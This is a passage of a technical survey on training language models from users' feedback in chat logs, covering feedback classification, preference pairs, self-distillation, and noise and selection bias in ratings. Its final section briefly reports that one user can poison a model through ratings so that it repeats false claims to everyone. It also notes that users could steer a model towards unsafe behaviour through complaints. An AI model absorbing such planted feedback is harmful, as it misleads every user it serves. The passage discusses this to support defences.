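One of the researchers read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare models. About a third of the conversations contained feedback. Of the 101 cases of feedback, 37 were rephrasings, 24 were requests for clarification, 18 pointed out an error and corrected it, and 13 pointed out an error without correcting it. Only 9 were praise, which makes sense because users may get a better answer by complaining but not by thanking the model.

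Other estimates vary widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs that users shared in exchange for free access. Liu and colleagues labelled every message in 34 WildChat conversations and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback, as well as 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The difference is too large to be due to sampling, and probably depends on whether a request for more detail counts as a complaint about the first reply or as the next step in the work.

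### Cases that do not fit

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, receives an ordinary one and then writes that it should be vegan. Nothing was wrong with the recipe, but the definitions above count this as an error with a correction because the user rejects the reply and explains how to fix it. The assistant would do better next time if it remembered this user's diet, but worse if it gave everyone vegan recipes.

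The example comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had the language model Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each piece of negative feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It decided that 47.9% would. A person checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%. So roughly half of the complaints in real conversations may not justify changing a model that serves everybody.

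Some messages belong to two classes or to none. One user in Liu and colleagues' data wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which praises what the model wrote but complains that it stopped. Another user, in the 2024 study, told a model they were interested in how it worked, got a general description and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The automatic classifier labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator thought it was a new question, and either reading is defensible. "Are you sure?" is also hard to classify, because users can doubt a correct answer.

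Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these conversations, they saw people thanking the model for complying with requests it should have refused. This was one reason they decided to train only on complaints.

A company with millions of conversations has to automate the classification, and language models are not very good at it. In the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) annotated, humans marked 101 passages as feedback. The open model Mixtral marked 134, of which 58 matched the human annotations. With a better prompt that included examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 55% of the messages in Liu and colleagues' complete conversations as positive, negative or no feedback. Human annotators also disagreed about whether a message contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.65 in the first study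 and 0.70 in the second. Mixtral never confused praise with complaints in the passages it found correctly, so its errors mostly add ordinary requests to the training data and don't reverse the reward.

The simplest way to use the extracted feedback is bandit-to-supervised conversion. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral to extract about 174,000 pieces of feedback from all the longer conversations in the collection. They then fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B on 8,448 replies that users had praised. With GPT-4 as the judge, the fine-tuned model beat the untuned one in 78% of comparisons, but a model trained on the same number of random replies won 75%. As with eBay's five-star translations, most of the benefit came from imitating the logged outputs and very little from the users' approval. Adding complaints as negative examples raised the win rate to 79%.

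### Preference pairs from complaints

A complaint can also indicate what the user wanted, and newer methods try to use this. One option is to turn it into a preference pair, which consists of a better and a worse reply to the same message. Developers usually train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

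Here y⁺ is the better reply, y⁻ is the worse one, and p₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the bracket is log 4 = 1.39. With β = 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8 = 0.22.

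The user has judged only one reply, so someone has to supply the other. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 do this in three steps:

1. GPT-4 looks for messages that express satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using nine criteria for each, such as gratitude or a request for revision. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.
2. It summarises what the user seems to want, for example short and direct answers.
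3. It answers the original message again with this summary in its instructions, along with a reminder that the response should be safe. The new reply becomes y⁺ and the one that the user complained about becomes y⁻.

In a second version, the small model being trained writes both replies, one with the summary and one without. GPT-4 then keeps only the pairs in which the reply written with the summary fits the user's preference better. The whole dataset has 20,281 examples.

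The researchers compared it with UltraFeedback, which takes its prompts from instruction datasets and uses GPT-4 rather than users to pick the better reply. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a reference model's. They are adjusted for length because LLM judges favour long answers.

| Model | Before | UltraFeedback, replies by GPT-4 | WildFeedback, replies by GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, own replies | WildFeedback, own replies |
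|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 42.6 |

WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by one or two points. But the two datasets differ in both their prompts and the source of their preferences, so the advantage may come from training on real requests rather than from what users said about the replies. Separating these explanations would require training on the same WildChat requests with new replies written without access to the feedback.

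DRIFT (Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training), a related method from 2025, also starts from user dissatisfaction. It pairs the reply that displeased the user, treated as the worse one, with a better reply sampled from the current version of the model as training proceeds.

### Guided rewrites and a user's history

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat users' messages.

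For guided rewrites, the model revises a reply using the user's next message, and the original and the revision form a preference pair. A language model also summarises each user's past conversations in a short description called a persona. The researchers add the persona to the prompt during training so that the model can learn which revisions suit which people. This is one way to handle the vegan pasta example, because the correction is then paired with a description of the user as vegan.

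The second method is for messages that got no feedback. The model writes 64 candidate replies, and a reward model scores each one given the user's persona. If a user's past messages show that they like statistics, replies with figures should score higher. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the pair.

The control for one method was rewrites from scratch, which used neither the original reply nor the follow-up, and for the other it was the same reward model without personas. The WildChat scores in the table come from held-out conversations, where OpenAI's o3 compared each reply with ChatGPT's original, taking the user's history into account. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult technical requests.

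| Training | WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without personas | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with personas | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the gain from guided rewrites also appears when the model isn't given the feedback. Including the user's follow-up message adds 5.7 points on the test that accounts for who is asking, and about one point or less on the two general benchmarks. Personas show the same pattern. This is to be expected if much of what people write in their next message concerns their own wishes.

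Quality control mattered more than either. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, and other low-quality pairs. Without these filters, guided rewrites raised the score on the WildChat test by only 2.5 points. Much of what the model learned therefore came from the reward model, which had learned from other people's preferences.

The set-up may understate how useful the users' messages were. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its replies with new ones written by Llama. But the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's replies, so a complaint about a missing example may now follow a Llama reply that includes one.

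They also simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a solution to a mathematics problem without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users always located the error correctly, which real students would not. The experiment also had no control that trained on solutions rewritten from scratch.

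### Comparing the model with itself

A model can often identify which part of its reply was at fault when given the user's complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability for training, without a classifier, reward model or second reply. The paper calls the method self-distillation because the model with the user's follow-up message in its prompt acts as teacher to the same model without it.

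Let x be the conversation so far, y the reply and o the user's next message. For each token y_i of the reply, they compute

A_i = log p(y_i | x, o, y_1 … y_i−1) − log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_i−1)

The first probability comes from the same model after the researchers add o to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. A token that becomes less likely once the model has seen the complaint gets a negative value. The update is REINFORCE with A_i as a separate reward for each token:

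θ ← θ + α Σ A_i ∇log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_i−1)

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been YES or NO only. The probabilities below are invented because the paper shows the values as colours rather than numbers.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | A |
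|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |

The comma gets nearly all the blame. The reply went wrong there, because the model could have stopped after "YES". The last two words are just as unnecessary, but once the model has written "YES, water", they are the obvious continuation with or without the complaint.

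Suppose that, after "YES", the model gives the comma a probability of 0.60, the end of the message 0.35 and everything else 0.05. The update then changes their logits by −0.92, +0.81 and +0.12, times the learning rate. The effect is like that of a translator's mark on "dicker", except that nobody has to mark anything and the size of the penalty depends on how relevant the complaint is to the token.

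If the user changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing. In the paper's example, the model drafts an email and the user's next message is a multiplication problem, so all the values are close to zero. The method therefore needs no separate step to decide which messages are feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, published in August 2026, instead chooses the update according to the type of feedback.

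The vegan pasta example shows a remaining problem with self-distillation. The model gives "parmesan" a much lower probability when the follow-up is in its prompt, and the update trains it to do the same without the follow-up. One such message has little effect, and the update would be right for a model that serves only that user. But in a shared model, the update doesn't depend on whether a complaint points out a factual error, expresses a personal preference or is made in bad faith. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in this way. Repeatedly training a model on its own judgments can also make it worse in the long run.

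Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 pairs of a reply and the user's follow-up, and then on a random sample of the same size from WildChat. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Benchmark | Before | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
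| Arena-Hard v2, technical | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every benchmark when the conversations contain a lot of feedback. They can't come from imitating the logged replies, which older versions of ChatGPT had written. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B directly on those replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation raised it to 46.1. But Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at technical requests after self-distillation. A run with the follow-ups shuffled among conversations, as the star ratings were in the eBay study, would have shown more directly how much the users' words contributed.

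The effects were much larger when the model adapted to one user. A simulated user who liked short, casual and simple answers commented on each reply, and after 50 comments an LLM judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original in more than 85% of cases. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 comments, the model adapted to the new ones. Real people would take longer to teach the model as much, because the simulated user made the same complaint every time.

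### The case against the content of feedback

Liu and colleagues asked whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that the user complained. They took messages whose replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new replies in two ways, given either the user's original message alone or that message with the first reply and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 conversations with each kind of reply. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder and come from real users.

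| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint not used | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint not used | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score of 26.0. Choosing conversations with complaints didn't help on WildBench either, since training on new replies to random messages always gave a slightly higher score than training on new replies to the messages that had led to complaints.

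One explanation Liu and colleagues consider is that WildBench questions spell out what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. This is plausible because the new reply takes the complaint into account, but the model learns to produce it from the original message alone. In the pasta example, it would learn to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe. Such a guess might turn out to be right when a question is vague, but it is a mistake when the question already contains all the requirements.

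They also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of reply. Given only the original message, the model scored the reply that used the complaint higher in 19% of cases on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. Given the complaint as well, it scored that reply higher in 48% and 44% of cases.

### Does the evaluation hide the benefit?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) think that the feedback was useful but the evaluation failed to detect this. They had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was then given the feedback and judged whether a revision had dealt with it. In a separate test, it was given the conversation and both revisions, but not the feedback, and picked the better revision.

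For part of the study, they planted errors in good replies to technical questions. One of their examples is a database command that should delete inactive users. Without its last condition, it deletes every user:

`DELETE FROM users`

The rest of the study used 1,000 pieces of real feedback that had passed the filter for relevance to everyone.

| | Large model, planted errors | Large model, real feedback | Small model, real feedback |
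|---|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without feedback | 86.3% | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with feedback | 95.6% | 89% | 53% |
| Cases resolved only with feedback | 205 | 215 | 274 |
| Judge picked the resolved revision in these cases | 54.6% | 34.0% | 54.0% |

Their argument rests mainly on the last row, which covers cases where only the revision made with feedback resolved the issue. A good judge should nearly always pick that revision. On real feedback to the large model, this judge picked the other one 63% of the time, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that feedback makes replies worse.

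They suggest two reasons. Revisions made without feedback contain more improvements in style, such as clearer formatting, which the judge seems to reward. Models also seem to miss the same problems when judging as when writing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the right one in 87.7% of cases where Gemini itself could have fixed the error without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback.

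The planted errors are good evidence that LLM judges miss real faults. The errors were objective, and human annotators mostly agreed with the verdicts on whether a revision had removed them (kappa 0.81). A judge that accepts a command to delete every user about half the time is a poor guide to quality. However, the feedback in this part was artificial. It came from a model that knew exactly what the error was, and it included instructions for fixing it. When the feedback revealed only that something was wrong, the large model's advantage shrank from 9.3 points to 3.4.

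The results with real feedback are harder to interpret, because a revision counted as a success if it addressed the feedback. A reviser that has read the feedback is bound to do better by this measure, even if following the advice makes the reply worse. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with these verdicts (kappa was 0.24 on 63 examples), so many of the 215 and 274 cases may be in the wrong group.

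How much this matters depends on how often the verdicts were wrong. Suppose the judge picks the revision made with feedback 80% of the time when only that one is really better, and 20% of the time otherwise. The verdicts would then have to be wrong in 43% of cases to produce the small model's 54%, and in 77% of cases to produce the large model's 34%. Wrong verdicts could therefore explain much of the small model's result, but they would have to be extremely common to explain the large model's.

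The judge also had no reason to prefer a revision with a table if the user asked for one only in the next message, which the judge hadn't read. Shi and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2024, when GPT-4 often failed to favour the reply that suited the user until they gave it the user's preferences as a checklist. This supports the criticism of the evaluation, but it also means that some of the judge's apparent mistakes were reasonable given what it had read. Liu and colleagues' reward model provides a partial check because it saw the complaint in one condition. There, its clear preference for replies that ignored the complaint shrank to nearly an even split. So the evaluation had hidden some of the benefit of using the complaint, but even with the complaint visible, replies that used it did not score better overall.

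Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) did not train any models, but they expect their findings to carry over to training. However, a biased judge doesn't easily explain Liu and colleagues' training results. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, and using the complaint mostly raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench, so the bias would have to affect WildBench but not MT-Bench. A simpler explanation is that the training taught the model to answer requests users hadn't made yet. Better judges would not solve that problem, but personas might, because they give the model some basis for guessing what a particular user will want.

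The argument about judges doesn't apply to tasks with a known correct output. On database queries, users' remarks clearly helped both Elgohary and colleagues' correction model and Labutov and colleagues' parser. In both experiments, however, crowd workers were told to explain what was wrong with a particular query, so their remarks were more likely to be about an error than a chat user's next message would be.

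## Noise, missing feedback and position bias

Users sometimes press the wrong button or misread an answer. These random mistakes slow learning, but they cancel out over many ratings. Collecting more ratings does not remove bias, however. If users tend to approve fluent translations regardless of accuracy, more ratings will only make the same wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Random mistakes

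Let r be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and suppose that users give the wrong verdict with probability e. A good output then gets approval with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the expected feedback is

(1 − e) r + e (1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e) r

If users rate outputs 1 for good and 0 for bad, and 20% of their ratings are wrong, good outputs average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so the difference between them is 0.6 instead of 1. At an error rate of 50% the difference disappears, and above that bad outputs score higher on average than good ones.

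This noise doesn't change the average direction of learning for a system that learns online by sampling. The constant e drops out of the average update for the same reason that a baseline does, leaving the true gradient multiplied by 1 − 2e. However, the developer needs more ratings. Suppose one system is right 45% of the time and another 55%. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, users approve 47% and 53% of their answers, and detecting this smaller difference equally well takes about (10/6)² = 2.8 times as many ratings.

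Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward matters more when a system learns from logged feedback. With the plain objective for deterministic logs (DPM), a bad output that 20% of users wrongly approve becomes more likely unless the developer subtracts a baseline.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) analyses a more general version for clicks on search results. Users who see a result click on it with probability ε₊ if it is relevant and ε₋ if it is not. The expected feedback is then ε₋ + (ε₊ − ε₋) r, and the formula above is the special case in which both kinds of error are equally common. Joachims et al. prove that with enough data this noise doesn't change which ranking system looks best, as long as ε₊ is larger than ε₋.

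The proof requires both probabilities to be the same for all outputs. If error rates depend on the output, random mistakes bias the feedback. Suppose shoppers approve 70% of product titles that are fluent but wrong, and only 60% of titles that are accurate but clumsy. Training on their verdicts would favour the wrong titles, and collecting more verdicts would not help.

### Wrong examples among the accepted ones

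The same rate of user error does more damage to a weak system than to a strong one, because a weak system gives users more wrong outputs to accept by mistake. In the live test with academic papers, Iyer and colleagues found that users accepted 6.3% of the wrong queries and rejected 6.1% of the correct ones. If a is the system's accuracy, the share of wrong queries among the accepted ones is

0.063 (1 − a) / [0.939a + 0.063 (1 − a)]

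| System's accuracy | Accepted queries that are wrong | Rejected queries that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 17% | 2% |
| 63.5% | 4% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 37% |

If a developer trained on accepted queries as if they were correct, about one example in six would therefore be wrong at the initial accuracy of 25%, and one in 27 at the final 63.5%. At 5% accuracy, most of the new training data would be wrong. For the same reason, flipping 20% of the verdicts made some of the weakest question-answering systems collapse. Rejections, however, become less reliable as the system improves, as the last column shows. In Iyer and colleagues' set-up, a mistaken rejection only wastes an annotator's time, but a developer who trains on rejections as negative examples would be discouraging many correct queries.

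The table assumes that users' error rates stay constant, but the researchers measured them only in the third stage. A better parser's mistakes may be harder to spot, because fewer of its queries fail to run. If users accepted 15% of the wrong queries at 63.5% accuracy, 8% of the accepted queries would be wrong instead of 4%. The 25% figure was also the rate at which users approved queries. With the measured error rates, it implies a true accuracy of about 21%, so a fifth of the accepted queries would be wrong.

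### Simulated raters

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much imperfect ratings slow down a translation system that learns online. They distorted the BLEU score of each translation in three ways before giving it to the system, and measured progress with the undistorted scores.

Coarse ratings are scores rounded to a few levels, like star ratings. For variable ratings, the researchers added random noise modelled on real people's ratings. They measured how far individual ratings were from the average for 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had rated out of 100. People agreed fairly well about very good and very bad translations, but a translation with an average of 50 could easily get a rating anywhere from 20 to 80. Skewed ratings are scores raised to a power. A power of 4 simulates a harsh rater and turns 0.3 into less than 0.01, while a power of 0.25 turns it into 0.74.

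Coarse ratings did little harm. Six rating levels worked as well as exact scores, and even with only 0 and 1 the systems improved by at least one BLEU point. Skewed ratings also did little harm at most settings, where the system kept at least 90% of its gain. Only the harshest raters did serious damage, reducing the Chinese-English gain by 35%, because nearly all their scores were close to zero. Variability in the ratings was the most harmful. Variability at a fifth of the human level had no effect, but the full human level reduced the gain by about 30%, and the gain fell quickly at higher levels.

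These results are encouraging for random error, but they don't cover bias. A skewed rater still ranks all translations correctly, and the added noise depended only on a translation's score, not on its content. Nguyen and colleagues note that real noise probably depends on the input. The crowd workers also saw a reference translation. Ordinary users don't have one, so their ratings may be less consistent.

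Naradowsky and colleagues applied the same distortions when choosing among eight finished translation systems, and report that their methods were robust. Averaging works well there because the ratings are spread over only eight systems.

### Stars or comparisons

The customers' star ratings on eBay were no more useful than shuffled ones, which corresponds to 1 − 2e being close to zero in the formula. In their 2020 overview of offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues cite these ratings as a case in which noise may prevent learning completely. A better rating task might produce more reliable feedback. Pairwise comparisons seem a natural choice, because people often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on one.

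Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. The translations formed 400 pairs, each with one translation from a general system and one from a system adapted to talks. The researchers chose pairs in which the two translations were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated single translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. The researchers repeated some items to check whether each person answered consistently.

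The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. For the ratings, it learned to predict the average score. For the comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each translation a reward and assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)]

If two translations have rewards of 1 and 0, people should choose the first 73% of the time. In the final step, a general translation system with a BLEU of 27.0 on talks learned from each reward model's scores. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. The correlation is between the reward model's scores and TER. Lower TER is better, so a good reward model should have a strongly negative correlation.

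| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, with each rater's scores standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Reward model's correlation with TER | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| BLEU after learning from the reward model | 28.1 | 27.8 |

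Raters agreed with each other no more when comparing translations than when rating them. Each rater was somewhat more self-consistent when comparing, but there were so few raters that this could be due to chance. Comparisons were hard when both translations were bad in similar ways, and ratings were hard when a long sentence contained one serious error.

Ratings, unlike comparisons, also let the developer correct for harsh and generous raters. The developer standardises each score by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Three stars becomes −2 for someone who averages 4.2 stars with a standard deviation of 0.6, and +0.75 for someone who averages 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8. This works only if each person rates many outputs, which most users of a public service don't.

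Errors in the students' ratings had little effect on translation quality. Replacing the ratings with scores computed from reference translations raised the final BLEU only from 28.1 to 28.2. Dropping the less consistent raters improved agreement a lot but left BLEU at 28.1. The small number of rated translations was a far bigger limitation, since a system with unlimited computed scores reached 32.5. Learning directly from the log of 800 ratings, without a reward model, gave 27.5.

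The experiment was easier than learning from customers in two ways. The researchers averaged the students' ratings of each translation, which removes much of the random error before training, whereas a live service usually gets one rating per output. They also trained the reward models on 90,000 other translations, with scores computed from references, to prevent overfitting. They did not report results for a reward model trained only on those 90,000 translations, so some of the 1.1-point gain may have come from the references and not from the students.

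### Missing feedback

Most users give no rating, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 1,000 people use a system and 100 of them are dissatisfied. If 5% of the dissatisfied users and 1% of the others respond, the developer receives 5 complaints and 9 approvals, so 36% of the responses are negative although only 10% of the users are dissatisfied. Having more users would not correct this bias if these proportions stayed the same.

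If the developer knew the two response rates, inverse propensity scoring would solve the problem. Each complaint would count 1/0.05 = 20 times and each approval 1/0.01 = 100 times, which gives 100 dissatisfied users and 900 satisfied ones. But the log doesn't show what the silent users thought. The same 5 complaints and 9 approvals could also come from a system that dissatisfies 36% of its users, if 1.4% of users respond whether satisfied or not. Two counts aren't enough to determine three unknowns (the share of dissatisfied users and the two response rates).

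Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), at the network company Cisco, tried to correct for this in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They report that users give feedback on 0.5% to 5% of interactions in deployed chat systems, and that feedback rates can differ by a factor of 10 to 30 between topics. They took 10,232 rated responses on 18 topics from UltraFeedback, 62% of which counted as good, and simulated users who gave feedback at different rates on different topics, and up to ten times as often when the response was bad.

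A simple average of this feedback put the share of good responses at 26%. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate to 38%. This corrects for people responding more on some topics, but not for dissatisfied people responding more within a topic. The best estimate, 55%, came from a statistical model with the rough assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users leave feedback and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to.

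The model's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions, such intervals always contained the true value, but they were typically 40 points wide, far too wide to tell whether an update improved a system by five points. The test also favoured the model, because its assumptions were close to the values in the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the model's estimate was 12.5 points off and the simple average was 2.5 points off, so a correction based on wrong assumptions can be worse than none. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of interactions that people have judged, which a developer should probably do anyway.

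Missing feedback can distort training less than it distorts measurement. Suppose approvals have a reward of 1 and complaints −1, and the system learns nothing from silent users. With the response rates above, an output that satisfies a share q of its users has an average reward of

0.01q − 0.05 (1 − q) = 0.06q − 0.05

This reward is negative unless the output satisfies more than 83% of users, but it rises with q, so better outputs still get higher rewards. With a baseline, a system that learns online would still shift towards better outputs.

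The ranking of outputs by average reward can change if response rates depend on the output. For example, a short answer and a long one might each satisfy 80% of users. The short answer has an average reward of −0.002. If few people read the long answer closely enough to complain, and only 2% of its dissatisfied users respond, its average reward is +0.004. Training would then favour long answers even though they satisfy no more users.

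*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how rarely professionals give explicit feedback. Over nine weeks, 372 Google developers exchanged about 36,000 messages with an internal coding assistant and rated only about 200 of its replies, or 0.6% of the messages and 2% of the conversations. A language model that classified the tone of the developers' messages found a signal in about 8% of them. These signals fill some of the gaps but are still one-sided, with about seven negative messages for each positive one. The classifier agreed with human labels in 75% of a sample.

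In the same study, developers who stopped using the assistant had been slightly more negative than those who stayed (the correlation was 0.15). If dissatisfied people leave, complaints will become rarer even when the system hasn't improved. The sample also excluded anyone who had made ten requests or fewer, so it missed people who gave up early.

### Position bias

Feedback is also missing when a search engine or question-answering system displays a list of results, because people look at the top of the list much more than the bottom and can't click on what they haven't seen. A result may therefore get many clicks mainly because an earlier system put it first, and a new system trained on those clicks will learn to keep it there.

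Joachims and colleagues model a click as the product of two probabilities:

P(click) = P(user looks at this rank) × P(result is relevant)

The propensity here is the probability that a user looks at a result, and the correction divides the result's clicks by it. Suppose everyone looks at the first result and 20% look at the fifth. In 1,000 searches, a first result that is relevant to 30% of users gets 300 clicks, and a fifth result that is relevant to 60% gets 120. The corrected counts are 300/1 = 300 and 120/0.2 = 600, so the fifth result should move up.

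Unlike the correction for a translation system's choices, the correction for position bias works even if the search engine always shows the same list for a query. The randomness it needs comes from users, who sometimes look further down the list.

The developer still has to find out how often people look at each rank. Joachims and colleagues measure this in a small experiment by swapping the top result with a lower one for some users. If 30% of users click a result when it is in first place and 6% click it when it is in fifth, people look at fifth place 0.06/0.30 = 20% as often as first. On a search engine for scientific articles, they made such swaps for a week, then trained a ranking system on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over three weeks. In a live comparison, users significantly preferred its results to the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

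Simulations with known relevance judgments show the difference between noise and bias. A system trained on clicks not corrected for position bias stopped improving early, and five times as much data made no difference. With the correction, the system kept improving and approached the quality of one trained on the true judgments. But with little data the uncorrected system was better, because the correction can give very large weights to a few clicks at rarely seen ranks. Capping the weights helped here too.

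Propensity estimates don't have to be exact, but overestimating the small ones is safer than underestimating them. If people look at a rank 10% of the time and the developer assumes 20%, a click there counts 5 times instead of 10, which still corrects half of the problem. If the developer assumes 2%, the click counts 50 times, and a few accidental clicks can dominate the training.

### When the correction fails

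Weighting clicks cannot make up for the missing feedback on a result that nobody could have seen, because that result has no clicks to weight. This problem affects any search engine that displays only its top results, and *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) addresses it.

People also trust the search engine, so they are more likely to click on an irrelevant result if it is near the top. The correction doesn't account for this, because it assumes that people who look at a result judge it equally well at every rank. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove that no choice of propensities can generally remove this trust bias. Dividing by the propensity can make up for clicks that are missing because nobody looked, but it doesn't remove the extra clicks that trust adds to irrelevant results.

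Suppose everyone who looks at a relevant result clicks on it. Everyone looks at the first result, and 30% of those who don't find it relevant click on it anyway. 20% of people look at the fifth result, and only 5% of those who look and don't find it relevant click on it.

| | First result | Fifth result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to | 40% | 50% |
| Click rate | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 | 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.105 |
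| Divided by the probability of looking | 0.58 | 0.525 |
| With the expected mistaken clicks subtracted | (0.58 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.40 | (0.105 − 0.01) / 0.19 = 0.50 |

Dividing clicks by the probability that a user looks at the result still leaves the wrong result ranked first. Vardasbi and colleagues first subtract the click rate that an irrelevant result would get at the same rank, then divide by the difference between the click rates of relevant and irrelevant results at that rank. This recovers the true relevance, and in their simulations it came closer to the best possible ranking than earlier methods. However, the developer must estimate how often people make mistakes at each rank as well as how often they look.

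### Malicious ratings

Some users give false feedback on purpose, and they don't need to give much because so few others respond. If honest users rate 200 replies, as the Google developers did, someone who submits 100 false ratings supplies a third of the data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with no special access could use ratings to make small language models repeat false claims to everyone. Morandi and Viswanathan's correction assumes honest feedback, and they leave deliberate manipulation as an open problem.

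Most methods for cleaning noisy data look at one example at a time, but a single false rating looks just like an honest mistake. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) reports that estimating how far to trust each user works better, because people who give bad feedback to chatbots tend to do so repeatedly. This held on both a purpose-built benchmark and data from a deployed system, though some kinds of troll remained difficult to detect.

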